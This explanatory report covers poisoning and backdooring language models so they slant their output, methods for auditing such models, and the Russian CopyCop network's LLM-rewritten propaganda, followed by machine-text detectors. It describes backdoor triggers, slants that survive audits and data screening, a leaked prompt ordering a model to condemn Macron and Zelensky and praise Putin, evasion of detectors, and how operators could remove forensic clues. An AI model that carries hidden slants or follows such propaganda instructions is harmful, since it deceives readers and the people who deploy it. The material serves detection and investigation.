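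Clean data may protect less well if it is mixed with the poisoned data from the start. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned training data with clean data can strengthen the poisoned data's effect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) finds that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. A larger training set may therefore weaken an attack less than expected.

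Attackers may not need access to the developer's data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated that comments planted by outsiders on websites could reach the final training set through 0.13% of crawled web pages. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training collection.

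Graf and colleagues then trained small models on data containing a very small proportion of comments that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The models came to favour the same brand. Later training to follow instructions weakened this preference, and the larger models kept less than 15% of the original effect. They also looked at a cleaning step in which developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. About two-thirds of the planted opinions survived this rewriting, presumably because a faithful rewrite preserves the opinions in a text.

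### Testing a model against a list of names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed a test that needs only the ability to send texts to the model and receive its outputs. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of test articles and a list of names that someone might want to slant.
2. Run each article through the model as it stands, and again with one of the names inserted.
3. Convert both outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measure the distance between them.
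4. Average the distances over all the articles, and repeat for every name.
5. Flag any name whose average distance is unusually large.

The test doesn't require knowing what the slant is, since any slant should move the output. To decide what counts as unusual, it uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. If x is the average distance for one name and M is the median over all names, the MAD is the median of the gaps between the names' averages and M. The test flags a name if

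(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

The constant 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations when the distances follow a bell curve.

Suppose five names have average distances of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.30. The median is 0.12 and the MAD is 0.01, so the last name scores about 12 and the test flags it. With the mean and standard deviation, it would score only about 1.8 and the test would miss it, because the outlier raises both.

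The researchers tried this on three models spun with the trigger "Twitter", using 40 company names from the Fortune 500. The test identified the models as spun and "Twitter" as the trigger. It also gave "Facebook" a high score, probably because the models represent the two names as similar in meaning. This might help an investigator, since a high score for a related name could point towards a trigger that isn't on the list.

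A threshold of 2.24 is fairly loose for a list of this length. If the distances for an honest model followed a bell curve, about one name in 80 would exceed it by chance, and roughly two in five honest models would have at least one false alarm on a list of 40. A flag is therefore a reason to read the outputs for that name, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

The need for a list of names is a more serious limit. A test of company names is unlikely to expose a slant about a local politician. Longer lists require more computation because the model has to process the whole test set again for each name. With the 11,332 test articles in the BBC collection, 40 names would mean about 450,000 extra summaries.

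An attacker who knows about the test can train the model so that inserting the name changes the output less, but this also reduces the slant. One of the correction terms already pushes the model this way. When the researchers gave the corrections their full weight, ROUGE-1 on articles with the trigger was 41.7, the same as for the original model, but only 43.1% of the summaries were positive. At a quarter of that weight, ROUGE-1 was 40.2 and 65.3% were positive. An attacker might still settle for a slant weak enough to stay below the test's threshold, since a small bias repeated over thousands of articles could be useful.

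### Planting a slant in newer models

Finding slanted examples is largely no longer a problem, because a capable language model can write them on request. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 pairs of questions and negative answers about a public figure, plus 100 ordinary pairs on other subjects, and trained four open models on them. Mistral-7B changed most, and 88% of its answers about the person were negative after training. The most resistant, a small DeepSeek model, still gave negative answers 73% of the time.

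*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam et al., 2026) compared five ways of planting a slant about abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden in Llama 2. The most effective method used GPT-4 to write slanted answers, then trained Llama 2 on them without the instruction that had produced them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average negativity of the model's answers rose from 0.13 to 0.37 in one version and 0.48 in another. Its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, stayed at 0.46, so a user who checked only that score would not notice the slant.

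Positive slants barely worked, with a best average of 0.11. Llama 2's responses on these topics were already so polite that there was little room to make them more positive. Positive spin had more room in 2021 because fewer than half of the BBC news summaries were positive to begin with. It may therefore be easier to plant hidden hostility than hidden praise in current chat models.

Both studies tested answers to questions. A model trained to be hostile towards a politician in conversation would probably also slant its summaries, but neither study measured this.

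Das and colleagues also tried to remove the slants. Training the model further to smooth out irregularities in its internal activity left some of the negativity and substantially lowered the model's MMLU score. Comparing the model's output with a trusted second model's and replacing suspicious words worked much better but doubled the computation required. An operator who has a trusted model of the same quality could just use that model instead.

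### Vetting a downloaded model

Several groups have looked for ways to check a model without knowing what is hidden in it, and simply questioning the model seems to work poorly. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour one politician. Questioning the models revealed nothing unless the auditor knew the politician's name, but screening the training data did find the poisoned examples.

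Most people who download a model never see its training data, and even those who do can screen it and miss a slant. For *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers told a model to write favourably about a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it answered unrelated requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it. A model trained on the remaining answers could still pick up the preference.

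Methods that examine a model's internal activity look more promising. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but never encounters the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of varied prompts and look for the groups where the models' internal activity differs most.

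One of their test models favoured redistributing wealth, but only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Testing a list of names would not have found this trigger. Prompts that met both conditions differed from ordinary ones by about seven standard deviations. Related prompts that didn't activate the slant also stood out, so an auditor could get close to the trigger by chance. But the researchers had placed a few of the 518 groups near the hidden triggers, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

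The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outsider can't use it on a model available only through a company's website. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

Scanners that search for an exact trigger phrase do well against simple backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The poisoned models produced a fixed output when triggered, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. A spun model has no fixed output, so it is probably harder to detect.

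Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. The method failed in all 16 cases where an attacker had trained the model to defeat it.

### Whether this has happened outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents anyone distributing a rewriting model with a deliberate hidden slant. Researchers have found slants in released models but can't tell whether they were deliberate.

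Min and colleagues asked each of five released models 360 questions about 12 sensitive topics. They flagged a model when it gave nearly the same answer every time and most of the other models disagreed. This happened in 9 of the 12 topics. For example, Mistral consistently described Tesla's corporate governance positively. The researchers make no claim about intent, because the ordinary mix of texts in training data can produce the same pattern.

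Haselhorst and colleagues found a weaker signal of political censorship in two Chinese models. Prompts on subjects sensitive in China stood out by four to five standard deviations in Qwen2.5, but by less than two in DeepSeek. The difference seems to come from the later stages of training, though the method can't show whether the developers intended it.

Model-sharing sites give people an opportunity to distribute slanted models. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered them so that they rarely refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these, and some have had millions of downloads. A propagandist whose usual model refuses to slant articles might well choose one, and it could contain a slant that somebody else trained into it. Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch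 off known backdoors in 16 models, and found no method that worked reliably without knowing the input that triggers the backdoor.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried this, since a slant in favor of one name is hard to notice. But a simpler explanation is that most people who want slanted text have an easier way to get it.

### Training a slant compared with asking for one

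Training a model to slant its output is cheap by most standards. In 2021, one spinning experiment took 22 hours on a single consumer graphics card. A researcher also planted a backdoor in an open model for less than $100, according to *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* on the French technology site Developpez.com, but that backdoor ran malicious code and didn't slant text.

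Slanting a model's output with a written instruction takes almost no effort. The prompt in *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) consists of a news article, its headline, the name of a political perspective and a request for a summary. The user can change the slant by replacing one word. Changing the slant of a trained model would require new examples and another round of training, and the retrained model might still fail on some articles. An instruction also works with much stronger models than most attackers could train.

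Training a slant into a model makes sense when the attacker doesn't control the system that runs it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that an attacker who could alter the model's inputs could simply add the slant there. A trained slant can reach a newsroom or translation service whose staff would refuse to slant text themselves. It may also suit an insider who chooses the model but expects colleagues to check its instructions.

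Influence operations that run their own websites have neither problem, and CopyCop slanted its articles by giving the model written instructions. An investigator who finds a site full of slanted rewrites should therefore look for such instructions before suspecting that the model was trained to slant its output.

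## The CopyCop network and how its rewriting was uncovered

CopyCop is a network of imitation news websites run from Russia. Its operators take articles from real outlets, have a language model rewrite them, often with a political slant, and publish them under names such as *The Boston Times* and *Miami Chronicle*. Insikt Group, the research division of the security company Recorded Future, named the network in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). Researchers at Clemson University had helped expose one of the sites, DCWeekly, in December 2023.

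The suspected operator is John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy who fled to Russia in 2016. In 2024, he said he owned several of the sites but denied they were part of a Russian operation.

Most articles on the sites are rewritten news, which makes the sites look like working newspapers. A few are fabrications, such as a story that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles. CopyCop is part of a wider operation that also produces fake videos and forged documents. Investigators call this operation Storm-1516, though some use the two names interchangeably.

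### DCWeekly before and after it adopted AI

The switch to machine rewriting is easiest to see at DCWeekly, because researchers saved nearly everything on the site. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the original outlet's name with their own.

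After that date the wording was new, but the researchers could often still match a story to an original published the same day that had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures. One article from the first day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers based the earlier level on the site's busier months, because output had slowed shortly before the switch and including that period would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the operators hiring more staff.

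The operators also switched their sources from a few highly partisan sites to Fox News and translated Russian state media. They no longer needed articles that were already slanted, because a model could now add the slant. Leaked notes show that they also used AI to choose articles. One note includes an importance score of 75 for a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the US tax agency.

To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article belongs to each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

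H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of the article, and so on. The entropy is 0 if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as the article spreads across more of them. The average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how mixed each article was, which isn't quite the same as how many subjects the site covered.

In a second analysis, the researchers scored June and October articles from 0 to 1 on particular subjects. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, but fell from 0.57 to 0.39 for US domestic news. The increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have intended this change, or it may have been a side effect of the new sources.

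### The instructions and the output

By March 2024, the operators had published more than 19,000 articles on their other sites. Most of the sites appeared to post automatically once an hour. The articles came from Fox News, Al Jazeera, the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde, and Russian media such as Gazeta.ru.

The operators sometimes published the model's instructions in the articles. More than 90 articles on one British-themed site included a request to rewrite the text "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". All of these articles were rewritten from La Croix or TV5Monde, so the operators probably used different instructions for different sources. Another leaked note described a tone that was cynical towards the US government and NATO, positive about Donald Trump and Russia, and negative about Joe Biden and large corporations.

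These notes show that the operators asked for a slant, but not how often it misled readers. Insikt Group did not systematically compare the rewrites with their sources, so nobody knows what share of CopyCop's articles were deceptive rewrites. Some of the material from Russian state media was probably misleading before the model rewrote it.

### How investigators linked the sites

Leaked instructions can expose an article as rewritten, but linking a dozen sites to one operator takes other evidence. Some pictures on *The Boston Times* had Russian filenames, which Insikt Group traced to headlines on Gazeta.ru. When the operators took a picture from a major news site, they almost always took the text of the same article too.

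Digital certificates provided a second link. Browsers use a certificate to check a site's identity, and one certificate can cover several sites. DCWeekly shared a certificate with another of the news sites and with a server that ran Matomo, a program for counting visitors.

Each site that used the Matomo server had its own number. Insikt Group sent the server requests with different numbers and found that it accepted 1 to 12 and rejected the others, so it was probably tracking twelve sites. The investigators could match each number to a web address by looking at the requests the sites sent to the server. They also found that one of the computers hosting the sites was in Russia.

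None of this evidence depends on an article's content, so it would link a football report rewritten from Sky Sports to the network as easily as a slanted story about Ukraine.

### What the operators changed after their exposure

Insikt Group published its findings on 9 May 2024. Between 10 and 12 May, the operators registered nearly all of the 120 new web addresses listed in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). They stopped using the Matomo server on the new sites, so they lost detailed visitor figures. They also moved most of the hosting from Russia to the United States and left fewer AI messages in the articles.

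However, they kept the image filenames. Two of the new sites used an image whose filename contained a full *Epoch Times* headline about a senator's warning of a terrorist threat. The two articles had different headlines and text, and both appeared within 24 hours of the original.

The new sites also had 1,041 invented journalists, usually exactly ten per site. A model almost certainly wrote their biographies, which repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist". More than 250 headlines on 58 sites included "Special Report" and a two-digit number, and the number differed between articles about the same event. The operators had fixed several of the weaknesses that exposed them in May, but automating more of the work created new patterns.

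### The move to self-hosted models

In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Insikt Group counted more than 300 new CopyCop sites in the first nine months of 2025, including 94 aimed at Germany and at least 141 posing as French news outlets. Some published in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

The leaked text from 2024 had pointed to OpenAI's models. By 2025, the operators were probably running their own copies of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, in versions that other people had altered to remove its refusals. Several pieces of evidence support this:

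- At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the Russian news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
- A French television interview with Dougan showed a script with a function for restarting Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines.
- A web address linked to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
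- *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury have linked the funding of Dougan's AI servers to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The evidence for a particular version is weaker. One published article contained a message giving the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Insikt Group considered this roughly consistent with a Llama model whose cutoff was March 2023, then named two uncensored versions, Dolphin and Lexi, because they were the most popular. Models often give the wrong cutoff date, and popularity is weak evidence that CopyCop used either version.

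Self-hosting let the operators avoid monitoring by an AI company, but it seems to have caused more mistakes. Altering a model to remove its refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and these models were small to begin with. The operators had asked for output in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Sometimes the output was instead a message that the source was "not entirely clear" or that the model could not interact with external websites, and the script published it. Apparently nothing in the pipeline checked whether the output was a news article.

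### A checklist left in a published article

The most detailed study of the rewritten text is *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, August 2026). It compares 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites with 2,385 human-written articles from 12 sources, supplied by the publisher of the newspaper *Ouest-France*. Both collections run from December 2024 to December 2025.

The researchers used a language model to search for leaked instructions and similar traces. It flagged 238 of the articles, or 9%, and these came from 50 of the 84 sites:

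- 115 contained comments on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron.
- 81 contained an assumed identity, usually that of an expert with over 30 years of experience. Most of these were on one site.
- 42 contained English text, such as "But may be que".

These counts are approximate because nobody checked the model's labels against human ones.

One article opened with a checklist in which the model reported on its compliance with ten instructions. In shortened form, they were:

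1. Extract the article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep the essence and the people.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn Macron.
6. Condemn Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leadership.
8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Talk about Vladimir Putin positively.
10. Don't write about people the source doesn't mention.

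The fourth instruction removes attributions, which also makes the source harder to find. In this case, according to the model's output, it deleted references to *Le Point*, Britannica and others. By the same account, the eighth instruction did not apply because the source contained nothing about the French economy, but the model added some economic criticism anyway.

This article is a poor example of accurate news becoming deceptive because its source, which was about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, seems to have included conspiracy theories about intelligence agencies. A rewritten article about thefts of expensive bicycles may be a better example. It presented a minor crime story as evidence of national decline, accusing Macron's government of ignoring the thefts and so worsening "an already critical economic situation".

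### Comparing the rewrites with ordinary journalism

Icard and colleagues then looked for effects of the ten instructions across the whole collection.

| Instruction | Measure | Press articles | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the article and make it different | Share of articles with more than half their sentences in common with another | 2.5% | 10% |
| Don't mention other media | Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
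| Condemn the named leaders | Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Condemn the named leaders | Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation. The objectivity score is

objectivity = factual markers / (factual markers + subjective markers)

Factual markers include names, dates and numbers, while subjective ones include evaluative words and "we". A text with three factual markers for every subjective one scores 0.75. CopyCop's articles scored lower than the press articles in 19 of 20 topics. They were also more negative, especially towards the end.

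The researchers acknowledge that these differences can't be attributed to AI alone. The two collections differ in who wrote them, their purpose and the number of outlets, any of which could affect the scores. A human propagandist would probably also quote fewer people than a reporter. The match with the checklist makes the instructions a more likely cause, but the full checklist appeared in only one article. The collection is also not a random sample, because hosts were taking the sites down while the researchers were copying them.

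Repetition is useful evidence about a network but would work badly as a test of single articles. A platform that flagged every article sharing more than half its sentences with another would catch only about 10% of the CopyCop articles in these two collections, and would wrongly flag 2.5% of the others.

Icard and colleagues did not compare the rewrites with their source texts. They also did not test whether the model followed the tenth instruction, which would have shown how often it added people who were not in the original story.

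### Testing which model wrote the articles

The researchers also tested Insikt Group's claim that the articles came from Llama 3. They used RAIDAR, a method based on the idea that a language model asked to rewrite text changes machine-written text less than human writing. If a Llama model wrote the CopyCop articles, Llama models should change them less than they change press articles.

The test works as follows:

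1. Ask a candidate model to rewrite an article, using seven different requests such as "Improve this text in French."
2. Count the edits between the original and each rewrite. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, and the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other is the edit distance.
3. Convert each distance into a score and average the seven scores.
4. Compare the average for the CopyCop articles with the average for the press articles.

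The score is

score = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the model changed nothing. Turning "The bridge is safe" into "The bridge is unsafe" takes two single-character edits, and the longer sentence has 20 characters, so the score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Like ROUGE, the score measures wording and not meaning.

Icard and colleagues tested seven models. Insikt Group suspected Llama, Dolphin and Lexi. The other four were Mistral, Zephyr (which is based on Mistral), Gemma and Qwen.

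| Model | Suspected by Insikt Group? | Which articles did it change less? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | CopyCop |
| Dolphin | Yes | CopyCop |
| Lexi | Yes | CopyCop |
| Mistral | No | CopyCop, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | No | CopyCop |
| Gemma | No | Press |
| Qwen | No | No significant difference |

Five of the seven models fitted the prediction, so the test did not single out one model family. The researchers consider two possible explanations. The operators may have used Mistral models as well as Llama, or the two families may word text so similarly that each changes little when rewriting the other's output.

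The Gemma result also casts some doubt on the method. If the articles are machine-written, as the leaks strongly suggest, Gemma changed machine-written text more than human writing. A model's score may therefore depend on a text's style or subject as well as on who wrote it. Testing the method on similar French articles from a known model would show how reliable it is.

The test can rank only the models that somebody thinks to include. Adding more is slow, since each model took an average of 95.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

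### How far the articles spread

The bulk rewrites reached few people on social media. In June 2024, Insikt Group found little or no sharing of the network's AI-generated articles, except for those on one new French site. Of 35 US-themed sites it identified in 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or received any mention on social media. The other 29 only republished rewritten news.

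The fabricated stories did much better. One post about the supposed purchase of King Charles's former home got more than 250,000 views in 24 hours. Another, which spread a false story about a student dying in police custody in Paris, got more than a million. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated DCWeekly's false claim that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

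The rewrites may still make the fabrications more credible, because someone who follows a link to the yacht story finds it on a site full of ordinary-looking news. How often the rewrites are shared therefore understates their value to the operators, though nobody has measured the effect on credibility.

Wack and colleagues tested whether the rewritten articles could persuade people. They chose ten DCWeekly articles on the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it, and had 880 American adults read them. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant. Readers found the site about equally credible with either set of articles (p = 0.51).

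Rewriting therefore let the operators publish more without a clear loss of persuasiveness. But the older articles were already partisan, so the experiment doesn't show how much more persuasive a neutral report becomes when it is rewritten with a slant. The rewritten articles also came from GPT-3, and a newer model might write more persuasive ones.

### The operation in 2026

All the sites in Icard and colleagues' collection have shut down, but Storm-1516 is still active. The operation tried to stir up opinion before two German state elections in 2026, according to Hock (2026, *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*). In October its operators cloned a Ukrainian news site to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk (Shandra, 2026, *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine*). *Russian Storm-1516 influence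 operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (YAC News, 2026) describes false claims about three Democrats before the US midterm elections.

These cases involve invented stories, often published under a real outlet's name, rather than slanted versions of true ones. In *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reports that this impersonation of outlets increased by 850% in a year. It counted 906 fake reports under the names of 163 real outlets between March 2023 and September 2026, from three campaigns linked to the Kremlin.

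In November 2026, hackers published chats, emails and files from Dougan's computers. According to *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"* (Bernhard, 2026), the material includes a simulation of a program Dougan built to distribute disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. The material also shows that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, paid for his work. In 2022 and 2023, an associate whom earlier media reports place in a GRU unit regularly sent proof of payment for running the fake websites.

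The leak came from an anonymous source and is incomplete. Journalists at the German newsroom Correctiv checked samples against other data, and one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the leak. If the files are genuine, they support the links to Dougan, the think tank and the GRU that investigators had already drawn without access to internal files.

### Rewriting for other states and for profit

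Other organisations run similar sites for different reasons. CopyCop's operators occasionally copied *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, but Chinese state media have also reached readers through other imitation news sites. *Falsos Amigos* (2025), by the research company Graphika, describes a network that used AI to translate and summarise reports from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, and published them as the work of independent outlets. The main deception is about who produced the news, since a summary can convey exactly what CGTN reported while hiding its origin.

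Commercial content farms rewrite news for advertising revenue. In 2023 NewsGuard identified 37 sites that appeared to have used chatbots to rewrite articles from outlets such as CNN and Reuters without giving credit. The sites' owners have no particular reason to change what an article means, and the main victim is the publisher whose work they took.

Content farms also leave chatbot messages in their articles, repeat themselves and post around the clock. These clues reveal automated rewriting but don't distinguish political deception from plagiarism. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs the instructions given to the model, a comparison with the source texts, or evidence of who runs the site.

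### Which clues a careful operator could remove

Most of the clues that exposed CopyCop came from avoidable mistakes.

| Clue | What it revealed | How an operator could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and model messages in articles | The use of AI and the requested slant | Search each article for such text before posting |
| Picture filenames | The source article | Rename the files |
| Shared certificates and visitor-counting scripts | Which sites belonged together | Set up each site separately |
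| Web addresses registered in batches | New sites in the network | Spread the registrations over time and between companies |
| Repeated sentences, biographies and headlines | A common method of production | Compare new articles with old ones and vary the templates |
| Sharing by known pro-Russian accounts | Links to other influence operations | Build a separate audience |

The operators had removed some of the leaked messages by June 2024, but they never removed them all, even though a simple word search would have caught many of them. This may be because one small team was running hundreds of sites, or because being identified did them little harm. They had replacement sites ready within days of the first report.

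Known cases probably overrepresent careless operators, because leaked messages often draw attention to a site. Icard and colleagues found no leaks on 34 of the network's 84 sites, and they warn that the absence of leaks doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

Repetition is harder to remove from a large network, because the operators save money by reusing instructions and templates. The accounts that share the stories are harder still to do without, since a story on an unknown site reaches few people unless someone with an audience spreads it. But an operator who published only a few deceptive rewrites, on a site unconnected to any other, would leave almost none of these clues, and investigators would have little to examine except the text.

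## Detecting that a machine rewrote a text

When a site contains no leaked instructions and shares no servers with other sites, an investigator can still check whether the wording looks machine-written. Early rewriting tools were easy to detect because they swapped words for synonyms without regard to context, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" and "big data" into "colossal information". In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov found such substitutions in published scientific papers and named them "tortured phrases".

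Language models choose words that fit the context, so this clue has mostly disappeared. In a 2022 study that forms part of Wahle's thesis, people recognised machine paraphrases with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Models that Wahle trained on specific kinds of paraphrase reached 89.6% accuracy on plagiarised Wikipedia text, compared with 78.4% for people. On scientific papers, the models reached 66.5% and people 55.7%.

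### How detectors score a text

Most detectors that work from the text alone use a trained classifier, a measure of how predictable the text is, or a comparison with slightly altered versions of it.

Developers train a classifier to tell human writing from machine writing by giving it labelled examples of both. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) presents a small classifier that uses 14 measurements, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, then converts the total into a probability that a machine wrote the text. On equal numbers of human-written and machine-written texts, it was right 92% of the time. Larger classifiers start from a language model and learn which features of the text to use.

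The 2019 work on Grover, a model that could write articles in the style of particular news outlets, was among the first to propose detectors as a defence against machine-written disinformation. *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024) reports that researchers soon found that detectors failed when someone changed the generation settings or paraphrased the output.

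A classifier needs labelled examples that resemble the texts it will classify, including the human-written ones. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues trained one on news articles, mostly in American English, and machine-written continuations of them. It worked on the output of models not used in training, but not reliably on human-written articles from the BBC.

The second method measures perplexity, or how predictable the text is to a reference model. The detector runs the text through the model and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ,

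perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, because language models mostly pick likely tokens. Detecting machine-written text by its perplexity requires no labelled examples, but it does require access to a model's token probabilities.

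People also write predictable prose, for example in legal notices. Binoculars, a 2024 detector, allows for this by running two related models on the text. It compares the text's perplexity under one model with how improbable the second model's predictions at each point in the text are under the first.

DetectGPT, from 2023, measures how small wording changes affect a text's probability under a language model. It creates many variants of the text by blanking out short runs of words and having another model fill the gaps. A language model's own output is usually close to the most probable wording, so most variants are less probable, whereas changes to human writing may raise or lower the probability. Suppose a text has an average log-probability of −2.0 per token. If the variants average −2.4, the drop suggests that a machine wrote the text, but if they average −2.05, there is little evidence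 either way.

DetectGPT works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023) reports that, with those probabilities, it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on a collection of BBC articles. An investigator examining an unfamiliar website seldom knows which model to use. DetectGPT's successor, Fast-DetectGPT, usually relies on a stand-in for the model that wrote the text, and it saves time by sampling alternative tokens at each position instead of generating whole variants of the text.

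Anyone running a model can weaken probability-based detectors by raising its temperature, which makes the wording less predictable. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues found this very effective on news-like posts of about 500 characters.

Other methods include RAIDAR, the rewriting test that Icard and colleagues tried on CopyCop's articles. Watermarks and searches of stored outputs are also options, but both depend on help from the model's provider.

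### Rewritten machine text and rewritten human text

A student might use a model to paraphrase a chatbot's essay to hide where it came from, while a propagandist might have a model reword a reporter's article. A machine produced the final wording in both cases, but in the second, the reporter chose the facts, the quotations and their order. Deceptive rewrites of accurate news are usually of this second kind.

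Research on evading detectors has mostly studied the situation of a student who disguises machine-written text as human. Li, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Final Actor* that detectors should distinguish this from human text polished by a machine, because the two often have different consequences under rules on AI use. Their proposed detector labels them separately, using four categories instead of the usual two or three.

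In July 2026 a benchmark measured how much the difference matters. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human-written English texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally between BBC news articles, short stories and web pages. For each one, four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters:

1. wrote a new text on the same topic;
2. rewrote that machine-written text;
3. rewrote the human original.

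Perrone and Romano told the models to rewrite the texts by preserving the meaning and the facts, adding nothing, and changing the wording where possible. They didn't mention detectors. They then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human originals, and counted how many texts of each type it flagged.

| Detector | Method | Machine-written text | Machine text after rewriting | Human text after rewriting |
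|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison with alternatives | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | Perplexity | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | Trained classifier | 1.9% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Defense | Trained classifier | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The two strongest detectors caught more than nine in ten machine-written texts but fewer than a third of the human-written texts that a machine had rewritten. RADAR's developers trained it to withstand paraphrasing, and it did when a machine had written the original text. But Perrone and Romano cite a test in which RADAR's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 45.4% when software chose paraphrases specifically to lower its score.

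A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most rewritten texts at a strict threshold. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 on rewritten human text but missed 69% of those texts at the 1% false-positive threshold. A newsroom or platform that must keep false accusations rare would have to use a threshold about that strict.

Detection rates may be low because a faithful rewrite keeps the names, quotations and order of events from the reporter's original. A reference model can't easily predict these, however smooth the new wording is.

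The comparison is imperfect because the models changed the human texts more than the machine-written ones, with average edit distances of 0.60 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perrone and Romano therefore don't attribute the whole gap to who wrote the original. But a heavier rewrite replaces more of the person's wording with the model's, which should, if anything, make it easier to detect. Shan and colleagues found that edited texts were easier to tell from human writing when the machine had changed more.

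The rewrites of human texts were also about a fifth shorter than the originals, although the instructions were to keep roughly the same length and omit nothing important. The benchmark doesn't show which facts the rewrites left out.

ARB's results may not apply to larger models or other languages. More importantly, none of the five detectors was designed to find machine editing in human text, though newer detectors have been.

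### Measuring how much a machine changed

About two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to modify the user's own text, according to an OpenAI study cited in *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025). A detector that only labels texts "human" or "machine" doesn't suit such texts. EditLens instead scores each text from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely machine-written).

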